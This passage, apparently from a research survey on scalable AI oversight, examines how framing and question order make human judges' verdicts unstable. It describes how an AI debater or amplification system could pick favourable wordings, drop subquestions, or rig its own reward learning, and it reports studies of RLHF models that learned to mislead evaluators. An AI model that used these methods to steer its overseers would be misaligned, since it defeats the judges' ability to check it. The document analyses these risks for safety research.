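| P, Q, then "P and Q"; or Q, P, then "P and Q" | P yes, Q yes | "P and Q" yes | Approve |
| P, "P and Q", then Q; or "P and Q", P, then Q | P yes, "P and Q" no | Q no | Refuse because of the liver risk |
| Q, "P and Q", then P; or "P and Q", Q, then P | Q yes, "P and Q" no | P no | Refuse because of the studies |

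List called this path dependence, and he proved that it occurs exactly when the votes people would cast on the separate claims violate certain requirements of rationality. The result applies to individuals as well as groups. An official might accept each of the ten steps of an argument but reject the argument as a whole. As with the panel, the final verdict will then depend on whether the whole argument comes up before or after its last step. Order effects in surveys occur because an earlier question changes what people think, but in path dependence people's opinions stay the same, and the outcome depends on which ones the protocol leaves out.

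List also showed that path dependence makes a procedure vulnerable to strategic agenda setting and voting. Ben wants the panel to refuse the trial because of the liver risk. If the panel votes on P and then Q, he can get this result by pretending to doubt the studies, so that P fails by two votes to one. Anonymous judges who see only one leaf have less opportunity to manipulate the outcome than the system that writes the questions, particularly in amplification, where each subquestion can depend on the answers so far. By choosing what to ask next, the system could determine whether the panel approves the trial and, if not, whether the official reason is weak studies or the liver risk.

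## What counts as the right answer when the verdict moves

An AI system that picks a favourable wording can lead a judge into error only if some other answer was right. In the invented liver-damage example, 70 per cent of officials accept the risk under one wording and 40 per cent under the other, but the two figures don't show which of them is distorted. Economists face the same problem when they advise governments to give people what they prefer, then find that the preference depends on how the question is worded. They and philosophers who study rational choice have proposed several standards for the right answer. These standards give different answers for the liver-damage leaf, so whether an oversight protocol got it right depends on which standard is used.

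### Correcting for error

One view is that people have settled preferences, but framing distorts the answers they give, so an adviser should estimate the distortion and subtract it. Critics call this preference purification. Irving and Askell take a similar approach when they appeal to the answer a person would give with their biases corrected.

The official counted losses double and so kept whichever trial protocol the question presented as current. The new protocol was 10 points better on evidence and 6 points worse on safety. If doubling both kinds of loss was an error, correcting it makes the new protocol better by 4 points. But if the official believes that safety deserves double weight, the only error was doubling lost evidence too. Correcting that makes the old protocol better by 2 points, because 10 − 12 = −2. Both corrections give an answer that no longer depends on the wording,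 but the answers differ, and the official's choices are compatible with either correction.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach relies on an implausible picture of a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. One of their examples is a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the cafeteria displays them. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, this customer may still want cake more when they see it first. That would be an odd fact about their appetite, not a mistake in reasoning. The same could be true of an official's reactions to the two liver wordings.

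*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without assuming a perfect reasoner inside each person. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and requires only that purified preferences be coherent. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but coherence settles very little about the liver-damage leaf, because it is coherent to accept the risk under both wordings or to refuse it under both.

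Purification works best when someone has a clear goal and misjudges how to reach it. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, people wanted more money, so a developer could safely treat choosing the dominated pair as a mistake. A developer who wants to call a result on the liver-damage leaf correct by this standard needs a theory of which reactions to liver damage are errors. In adopting such a theory, the developer would decide much of what the protocol was supposed to leave to the judge.

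### Keeping what every frame agrees on

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, define a relation on choices alone, without guessing at hidden preferences. In this relation, x beats y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options or the frame.

| Doses on offer | Choice when the question counts unharmed volunteers | Choice when the question counts harmed volunteers |
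|---|---|---|
| Low, medium | Low | Low |
| Medium, high | Medium | Medium |
| Low, high | High | Low |
| Low, medium, high | Low | Low |

Under the first wording, the choices between pairs form a cycle, but Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not. Low beats medium because the official never chooses medium when low is available, and medium beats high because the official never chooses high when medium is available. Low and high are unranked because the official has chosen each while the other was available. Low is therefore the only dose that no other dose beats. But if the regulator can choose only between low and high, the relation does not determine which is better.

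A cycle cannot arise as long as people choose something from the full set. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Offered all three, the official could not choose B with A available, C with B available or A with C available, so no choice would be left. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes contradicting what people choose.

If only verdicts that survive rewording count as right, many of the questions that matter here have no right answer. Suppose that every official who refuses the liver risk under the favourable wording also refuses it under the unfavourable one. Then 40 per cent accept it under both wordings, 30 per cent refuse it under both, and 30 per cent switch, so neither acceptance nor refusal has a majority under both wordings.

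The word "never" is also too strict for people who make mistakes. If an official accidentally picks the wrong option 5 per cent of the time, the chance of no mistakes in 20 comparisons is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The relation would therefore leave out a good ranking almost two times in three, unless the overseer allowed a few exceptions.

An overseer still has to decide what to do with the unranked pairs. Falling back on a default, such as refusing the trial, gives an advantage to anyone who wants that default. Adding another wording can remove a ranking but never create one, so they can trigger the default by finding a single wording that changes the answer.

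Treating both options as permissible has a subtler flaw. Suppose a low-dose trial with weekly blood tests is better than the same trial with monthly tests under every wording, and a high-dose trial is unranked against both. A system that may switch between unranked options could move from low dose with weekly tests to high dose, and then to low dose with monthly tests. Each switch is permissible, but the official ends up with a plan that is worse than the original under every wording. As with amendments approved one at a time, comparing each plan only with the previous one would not reveal the problem.

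The overseer could also discard some of the evidence. Bernheim and Rangel concede that their relation is "not universally discerning" and allow principled refinements. Discarding answers from officials who misread the figures is easy to justify. But if the overseer discarded a wording because it seems alarming, that would be preference purification again, since someone has to decide how alarming a wording ought to be.

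The remaining option is to report that there is no verdict and pass the question to someone with the authority to settle it. This is probably the most defensible use of the relation. A result is then correct if no admissible wording would have reversed it, and the protocol returns no verdict in all other cases.

### Asking again once the conflict is visible

In 1952, at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between gambles. Savage was developing a theory of rational choice, and his answers violated it. In the version Savage later published, the first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people choose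 the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2.5 million in the second.

Both choices can be described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Whichever option the person takes, 89 of the tickets pay $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The other 11 tickets offer the same alternatives in both choices. Savage's sure-thing principle holds that outcomes common to both options should not affect the choice, so anyone who takes the certain $500,000 should also take the 11 per cent chance of it. After laying the problem out this way, Savage changed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

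His method suggests a standard: after people see the inconsistency, whatever they endorse counts as right, and no outsider corrects their preferences. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this with 29 people and hypothetical gambles of the same kind. Each person read an argument against their own choices and then chose again. Few changed their minds, and breaking Savage's principle remained the most common pattern.

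Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the principle and 87 followed it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following it, and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. Although 65 people changed sides, the number who broke the principle only went from 60 to 61. A related experiment found that people switched just as readily when they read both arguments, so they were probably not just obeying the experimenter.

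Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a more encouraging result by asking about the principles first. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity, and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. About 85 per cent did, on average, while only about 10 per cent wanted rules that prescribed the opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each rule beside the choices that conflicted with it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

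Of 468 conflicts between people's choices and a rule, people resolved 47 per cent by changing their choices and 13 per cent by dropping the rule, and left 37 per cent unresolved. For transitivity, they changed their choices in 66 per cent of 41 conflicts and dropped the rule in 5 per cent. For independence, a general rule that covers Allais's problem, they changed their choices in only 34 per cent of 96 conflicts and left 47 per cent unresolved. Some conflicts may have gone unresolved because people were tired. In a version where rejecting a rule cost a dollar, people left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last.

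People may adjust their choices to fit any rule they have agreed to. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent too. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and found that people clearly favoured the standard rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the requirement that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed.

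Bayle and colleagues then tested that second rule on 451 new participants. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite, so they left most violations of both uncorrected. The endorsements were also less impressive than in the original, with 78 per cent of participants endorsing the rule and 51 per cent endorsing its opposite. At least 29 per cent therefore endorsed both.

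Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the standard rules look better than they are. They left out the opposites, since the comparison may have favoured the standard rules. For most of their 237 participants, they also displayed the lotteries so that people could see when they might regret a choice. This time, only 68 per cent endorsed transitivity. In about 240 cases, a person broke a rule and then responded in a way that was easy to interpret. In 70 per cent of these, the person kept the choice and rejected the rule, and in 30 per cent they endorsed the rule and corrected the choice. Deliberate violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity.

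The studies disagree partly because the researchers counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had endorsed the rule beforehand. But the studies also suggest that whether people change their minds depends on how someone presents the conflict to them. That presentation is itself a frame, and in a debate the debaters would provide it.

All these experiments concern gambles, and most test more complicated rules than description invariance. Herweg and colleagues describe the closest to a plain change of wording, a survey on retirement investments. People who answered two versions of a problem separately and then saw them together tended to make their answers consistent.

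For the liver-damage leaf, this standard leaves the decision to the 30 per cent of judges who switch. If more than a third of them settle on accepting the risk after seeing both wordings, they form a majority with the 40 per cent who accept it under either wording. There is then good reason to treat the verdict as the judges' own, though the reason is weaker if a different explanation of the conflict would have changed the result.

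### Frames that bring out different reasons

Counting revisions doesn't show why people stand by inconsistent answers. Mongin (2019) recommends reviving a neglected group of experiments from the 1970s, inspired by Allais. These experiments asked people to explain their choices and used their reasons to judge whether the choices were rational. If the reasons are good, the inconsistency may not need correcting.

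The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects. One example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his fleet, and prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon need not be confused, because each description brings out a real reason for or against the act.

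Agamemnon still has to choose. Some commentators who agree that frames can matter rationally would say that his preferences are incomplete, and that he has yet to decide how to weigh his duties against each other. Standard decision theory offers little help because it assumes he has already weighed them. On this reading, a verdict that changes with the frame suggests the judgment is unfinished, and an overseer who treats either version as final is acting too early.

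The defence also needs a reason that one frame brings out and the other leaves in the background. Some descriptions of the drug trial would qualify. "Twelve of the 600 volunteers will suffer liver damage for the sake of future patients" raises the question of what a regulator may ask of a few people. "Each volunteer accepts a 2 per cent risk to help test a better heart drug" draws attention to consent and to the benefit. A thoughtful official could find both considerations important and feel torn between them.

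It is much harder to name a reason that appears in "2 in 100 harmed" but not in "98 in 100 unharmed", apart from a hint about the writer's opinion. DeKay found that complete descriptions narrow the framing gap but don't close it, so such shifts probably have more than one cause. The remaining gap could be error or unresolved conflict, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

If Bermúdez is right, an overseer can check whether the judge considered the reasons that each frame brings out. Two judges could pass that test and still reach opposite verdicts, so passing it makes a verdict defensible but not necessarily the only correct one.

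### Leaves with a fact behind them

These doubts are much weaker when a leaf question has a factual answer. Whether 600 volunteers are enough to reveal a rare side effect depends on arithmetic, however the question is worded. Likewise, when the official forecast probabilities of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.375 that a side effect would stop the trial, at most one could have been right, even if nobody ever learns which. In these cases bias is an error, and an AI system that exploits it makes the verdict less accurate.

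When a question has a factual answer, it also makes sense to combine answers from different wordings. If the true probability is 0.25, estimates of 0.20 and 0.375 are off by 0.05 and 0.125, while their average is off by less than 0.04. The average isn't always closer than the better of the two estimates, but its squared error is never greater than the average of their squared errors. This argument requires a true value to measure the errors against. Averaging 70 and 40 per cent acceptance gives 55 per cent, a majority in favour, but there is no known true level of acceptance that 55 is likely to be closer to.

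Many leaf questions mix facts and values. "Does the consent form tell volunteers what they need to know?" depends partly on what the form contains and partly on what volunteers are entitled to hear. The liver-damage leaf can be split into "What share of volunteers will suffer liver damage?" and "What share is acceptable?" This split keeps framing effects on the value judgment out of the estimate, but the value judgment is still just as susceptible to them. Some philosophers hold that value questions have true answers too. If so, one of the two majorities is mistaken about the liver risk, but an overseer has no measurement that would show which.

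An AI system can act objectionably even if no answer is right. Suppose the regulator chooses between the two liver wordings by tossing a coin. There is then a 50% chance that a majority will accept the risk. If the system chooses the wording instead, it determines whether a majority accepts the risk. The regulator can object to this loss of control without knowing whether the trial deserves approval.

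The combining rule can keep track of which leaves have stable answers. In the drug trial, a firm no on the size of the trial leads to refusal under either wording of the liver-damage question, so the unstable leaf doesn't affect the verdict. If the other three leaves all get a firm yes, the liver-damage leaf decides the case, and an accurate protocol would have to return "no stable verdict", a value that the oracle in the debate proofs cannot return.

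## How optimisation could find and use unstable answers

In most framing experiments, researchers wrote the wordings by hand and compared only two or three. An AI system that writes subquestions can produce many more. The system proposes a split or a wording, a judge answers, and the system may get more reward if the answer supports its side. If the judge's answer depends on the phrasing, some phrasings get more reward than others even though the subject is the same, and training makes those phrasings more common.

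### The best of many wordings

Suppose an AI system claims that 600 volunteers are enough to reveal a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand. The claim is false, so every approval is an error. Suppose judges approve it with an average probability of 0.30 across all wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between wordings. If approval rates follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The most successful of 20 wordings therefore gets an approval rate of about 0.30 + 1.87 × 0.15, or 0.58, which means most judges accept a claim that most would reject under a typical wording.

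The same search also helps true claims, so it does the most damage when judges' approval varies more for the false claim than for the true one. The table compares the false claim with an invented true claim with an average approval of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Wordings tried | Best approval rate, false claim | Best approval rate, true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
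| 20 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The true claim is still slightly ahead with 20 wordings, but the false one overtakes it with 100. A protocol could therefore pass its tests with a weak system and fail with a stronger one, even though the judges and the claims are the same.

These figures assume that the system can predict exactly how judges will respond to each wording. If its predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the real approval rates, the gain halves and the best of 20 gets about 0.44.

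*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection in a project involving 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, a language model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. With the leading companies' models of the time, the extra shift averaged 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may have varied less, which left less to choose between. In the example above, that would mean a smaller standard deviation.

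Both effects are far smaller than the 28-point gain in the example. But people often have firm opinions about politics, and they may be easier to sway on a leaf question they have never considered.

A system may be able to predict judges' reactions without experimenting on them. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had a language model write slogans and product descriptions for a fictional clothing brand. GPT-5.2 estimated what customers would believe after reading each version, and the writing model used those estimates to revise its text. The researchers also asked 55 people about a real brand's description, and GPT-5.2's estimates came very close to the human average. The same ability could help a system influence its judges, though this check covered only one description.

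### Why no intent is necessary

A system can come to use manipulative wordings without planning to manipulate anyone. Suppose developers keep only the outputs that judges approve, and train the next version to reproduce that mix. At first, the system describes the liver risk as "2 in 100 harmed" in 99 per cent of cases and as "98 in 100 unharmed" in 1 per cent. If judges accept these wordings at the earlier invented rates of 40 and 70 per cent respectively, each round multiplies the ratio of favourable to unfavourable wordings by 70/40, or 1.75. The favourable wording appears in about 73 per cent of outputs after ten rounds, and in more than 99 per cent after twenty. The system never has to compare the two wordings or model their effect on people, because repeatedly training on approved outputs is enough to cause the shift.

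Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something similar in ordinary training. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Nobody told the models to mislead. After training, human evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely improved. In one set-up, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards.

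The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had detected a model with deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly. It did no better than chance on these models, so looking for signs of bad intent may be the wrong check.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and more time would probably have helped them. Their mistakes were also about facts, whereas the liver-damage leaf may have no correct answer. But a reward based on approval is the same whether an answer wins approval through a hidden mistake or a favourable frame.

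Telling a system to be honest may not be enough to prevent this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. A wording like "98 in 100 unharmed" would be even harder to prevent, because it is true and so doesn't break such an instruction.

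Training on approval also changes which errors remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the mistakes in AI-written research will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the AI is not scheming. Suppose half of a system's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, or 55 per cent overall. If the next version reproduces only the errors that got through, eight in nine of them are subtle, and the same reviewers catch about 28 per cent. The new version may well make fewer errors in total, so the system can improve, and appear to improve, while review becomes less useful.

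Splitting the work into leaves does not necessarily break this pattern. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that some subtasks will still need judgement, and argues that decomposition is useful only if people judge the subtasks more reliably than the whole. The liver-damage leaf is a smaller question than whether to approve the trial, but it isn't clear that people answer it more reliably. A system under this pressure would also tend to move the weak point of an argument into whichever leaf the judge is worst at judging.

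### The questions that debaters bring about

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving pointed out that the error rate a developer measures for judges depends on which questions the developer uses. The questions people normally meet (the natural distribution) may be very different from those that reach the judge once training has taught the debaters to play well (the induced distribution). An error rate of 1 per cent on natural questions is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in a debate.

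Suppose a debater can draft 100 versions of a leaf question, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance that judges will get it wrong in the debater's favour. The chance that there is at least one such version is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 300 versions it is about 95 per cent. If the debater can recognise these versions, it will use them, and the error rate on the questions judges see will be closer to 63 or 95 per cent than to 1 per cent.

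The natural error rate gives some protection if training changes the mix of questions only slightly. If no question becomes more than ten times as common, the error rate cannot exceed 10 per cent, but if some become a hundred times as common, the limit rises to 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Debaters may also write questions that nobody would normally ask, which the natural error rate does not cover.

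Errors can also cluster by subject. Questions about one heart drug make up a tiny part of everything a regulator considers, so its officials could be wrong about all of them and still have an overall error rate below 1 per cent. A debater arguing about that drug would need to exploit only those errors.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and collecting the leaf questions they produce. But these measurements apply only to those debaters, and further training could shift the distribution again. The natural distribution may be harder to determine, since nobody has a list of the questions people normally meet. For a value question, there may be no error rate to measure, only the share of verdicts that change when someone rewords the question. Irving's proposal to let an opponent reject a small share of the judge's answers also requires choosing between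 the two distributions, because answers that make up a small share of one can make up most of the other.

### Adversaries trained on human choices

AI systems can be trained to steer people's choices, at least in simple laboratory tasks. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict what people would do in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network, which could play far more rounds than human volunteers, and tested the adversary on new people.

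The first task came from a "choice engineering" competition, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether quantitative models influence choices better than psychological rules of thumb. People repeatedly chose one of two squares and learned whether it contained a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square but could decide when. It tended to place rewards behind the target square when people were likely to choose it, and behind the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

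In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how each person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 with a random order.

In the third experiment, people decided how much money to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a generous amount at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the method can also be used for good ends.

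In the first two tasks, the adversary was much like a debater who isn't allowed to lie, because it could change when people encountered rewards or rare symbols but not how many there were.

These participants' task was also very different from judging a debate. They made quick, repeated choices with little at stake, and none of them had to evaluate an argument. In the first task, the adversary got the network to choose the target option 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people. Adversaries were also less effective against a decision-maker they had not been trained for. One trained against a standard learning algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58 per cent of the time, and the one trained on human data got the algorithm to choose it 55 per cent of the time. Predictions may also fail when an adversary pushes people into situations unlike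 those in the original data. A debater would therefore need good data about judges in debates, which training on judges' verdicts would supply.

Developers often replace the human judge with a trained model, and an adversary can practise against that model any number of times. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tests language models on the task with two rewarded options and the one with the partner, to see how they respond to manipulation.

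An experiment on gambles comes closer to searching for inconsistent answers. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, trained a small neural network on people's choices between lotteries. They then used a search procedure to look for sets of choices that the network predicted people would make but that violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The search rediscovered patterns like the one Allais had found by intuition and found new ones.

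Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 of the pairs on more than 1,000 people, who were paid according to their choices. On average, between 7 and 11 per cent of responses violated the theory, depending on the type of pair. People violate it about as often in recent paid versions of the classic problems, so the automatic search did about as well as researchers had over decades. But around nine in ten responses were consistent with the theory, so a debater who relied on these pairs would rarely reverse a clear majority.

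### Riggable learning

Besides learning how to satisfy the judge, a system might also learn from the judge's answers what its goal should be. If it acts while it is still learning, it may be able to influence which goal it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a good learning process should have.

A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the system's actions can only reveal it. A weaker property is that the process is unriggable, which means the system cannot change on average which reward function it will learn. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum of P(h | π) × e(h)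 over all histories is the same for every policy π the system could follow.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. In this example banking is easier, so succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
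|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | None, since asking only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Decides the goal if they disagree, but the child can't tell in which direction | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Decides the goal, in a direction the child can choose | Riggable |

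In the riggable case, the child would still ask the mother even if doing so lost 1 point whichever goal the child adopts, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available from becoming a doctor. Yet asking the mother would be worse than asking the father by either standard, since it loses a point and doesn't help the child succeed as a banker or a doctor. Similarly, an AI system might propose a trial design that is slightly worse by both strict and lenient standards if that design leads to a question that officials answer leniently.

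The wording of a question may decide the verdict, but a system can't use it to push the verdict in a chosen direction unless it can predict which wording is more favourable. Once it can, the process becomes riggable. Better models of human judgement, which developers want for other reasons, could therefore turn a harmless dependence on wording into a way for the system to control the verdict.

A system can also benefit from not asking a question. In one of the simulations that Armstrong and colleagues ran, both parents were certain to say "doctor". If the agent asked neither of them, its goal remained an even mixture of banker and doctor, and it could collect half the banker's reward, so it avoided both parents and went directly to the money. An AI system that writes the subquestions might similarly leave out one whose answer it can already predict, and the judge would have no obvious way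 to notice.

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any such process uninfluenceable by defining the goal through a counterfactual. For the liver-damage leaf, the goal could depend on what officials would have said under a standard wording if the system had never acted. This removes the system's control over the goal, but somebody still has to choose the standard wording. The method also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, and a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

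### What could hold the search back

Debate has a natural defence, because the opponent can also search for wordings. If the opponent also tries 20 wordings of the false claim about sample size, the least favourable one has an expected approval rate of about 0.02. If judges who see both wordings end up halfway between 0.58 and 0.02, approval returns to 0.30, its level without any search. Even an opponent who tries only five wordings would bring it down to about 0.35. This is a strong reply to the argument, provided the rules let the opponent present a rival wording and judges weigh the two about equally. Amplification has no opponent to do this, and several of the formal debate protocols let the opponent dispute only a claim or its probability.

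Differences between people also make unstable answers harder to exploit. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied adversaries in the same kinds of task as the first two that Dezfouli and colleagues used, and classed 36 per cent of people as resistant. A wording that persuades one judge may put off another, so a mixed panel is harder to persuade than a single judge. But George and colleagues could partly predict who would be susceptible from people's earlier behaviour (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.60), and a system with a record of a judge's past answers might do the same. Evidence from conversations suggests the gain would be modest. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving language models personal information about the people they were talking to added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect.

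Many questions barely respond to framing. If the standard deviation between wordings were 0.03 instead of 0.15, choosing the best of 20 wordings would raise approval of the false claim only from 0.30 to 0.36. But the average effects in framing research may be a poor guide here, because a system that chooses how to split a question also chooses which subquestions to ask. It could avoid the ones with stable answers and build its argument around the others.

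Finding the best frame can also be computationally hard. Dütting and colleagues model a sender who picks a frame, which shapes the receiver's initial belief, and a rule for revealing evidence. If the rule is fixed, even finding an approximately optimal belief to aim for is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Small errors can also matter a lot. If an official approves a trial only when at least 75 per cent sure that the drug is safe, a frame that leaves the official 74 per cent sure doesn't win approval. When the sender controls the evidence as well, the problem becomes easier and small errors matter less. A debater who chooses both the wording and the passages to quote is closer to that case. A system also doesn't need the best possible frame, since in the first example an ordinary sample of 20 was enough for a majority.

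The system may not be free to search for wordings. Protocols differ in who writes the subquestions, and if a developer fixes every wording in advance, the system can choose only the evidence. Partial restrictions also help. If the system had to choose between two permitted wordings drawn from the same spread, the one that worked better for the system would get an approval rate of about 0.38, and most judges would still reject the false claim.

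## Oversight experiments with human and model judges

Most of the evidence that people's answers are unstable comes from gambles, surveys and moral dilemmas. Only a few experiments have tested people in the role they would have in AI oversight, judging an argument or an AI system's answer on a subject they don't know well. Many more have tested language models as judges, because developers often use models instead of people to save time and money.

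### Judges who saw one step each

In 2020, Ought ran what seems to be the closest experiment so far to oversight by leaf questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. Some judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others judged how well the quotations supported one subclaim. At least four people gave each step a probability, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

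Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 of these claim trees, 24 with a true main claim and 25 with a false one. Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones, and their median answer was 50 per cent for both. When judges saw the steps of the full trees, the results depended heavily on the rule for turning several people's probabilities into a pass or a fail.

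| A step passes if | Accepted claims that were true (precision) | True claims that were accepted (recall) | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest judgment is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| The 25th-percentile judgment is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The median judgment is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The results in the first row are probably too optimistic. Ought chose that rule because it gave the best results on the same 49 trees, and the precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of which were true.

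The rule also lets a single sceptical judge reject a claim, which would be a serious problem in larger trees. The trees had about 32 judgments each. If every judge of a sound step independently had a 2 per cent chance of giving it a very low probability, the rule would reject about 48 per cent of true claims. With 150 judgments per tree, it would reject 95 per cent.

Ought also examined nine false claims that had passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations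 as rebuttals, and no quotation in the review stated what the argument had left out. People who read incomplete fault trees similarly overlooked what was missing.

The 25 false claims come closest to testing a misleading decomposition. For each one, an expert who knew the claim was false chose subclaims to support it, and the judges saw only one step. Under the second rule in the table, about a third of these claims passed. But the experts were human, wrote one tree per claim, and did not test different versions on the judges.

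Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees and longer texts, but this experiment seems to have no direct successor. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites a 2021 project on summarising books in stages, with human feedback, as an early success for decomposition on realistic tasks. That project is about producing good work from parts, not about whether an adversary can fool a judge by choosing the parts.

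### Research questions from the model under review

In one experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the AI system that people were checking also wrote subquestions for them. The 106 freelancers who took part each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received a list of subquestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word meant.

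The lists did not help: people who had them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who did not. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Ten people who did the research without an AI answer scored 73 per cent.

One reason may be that the questions were not very good, which can happen even when the system that writes them is not hostile. Experts thought only about 40 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, the list contained at least one question the experts considered helpful, but people had to pick it out from the others.

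Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have counted every confirmed detail in the answer's favour. A wrong answer can contain five true statements and one false one, so someone who checks a few of them will mostly find support. A rule that requires every essential leaf to pass would help prevent this mistake.

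In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a weaker model about similar topics. Their accuracy was 71 per cent, again lower than the model's 75 per cent. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

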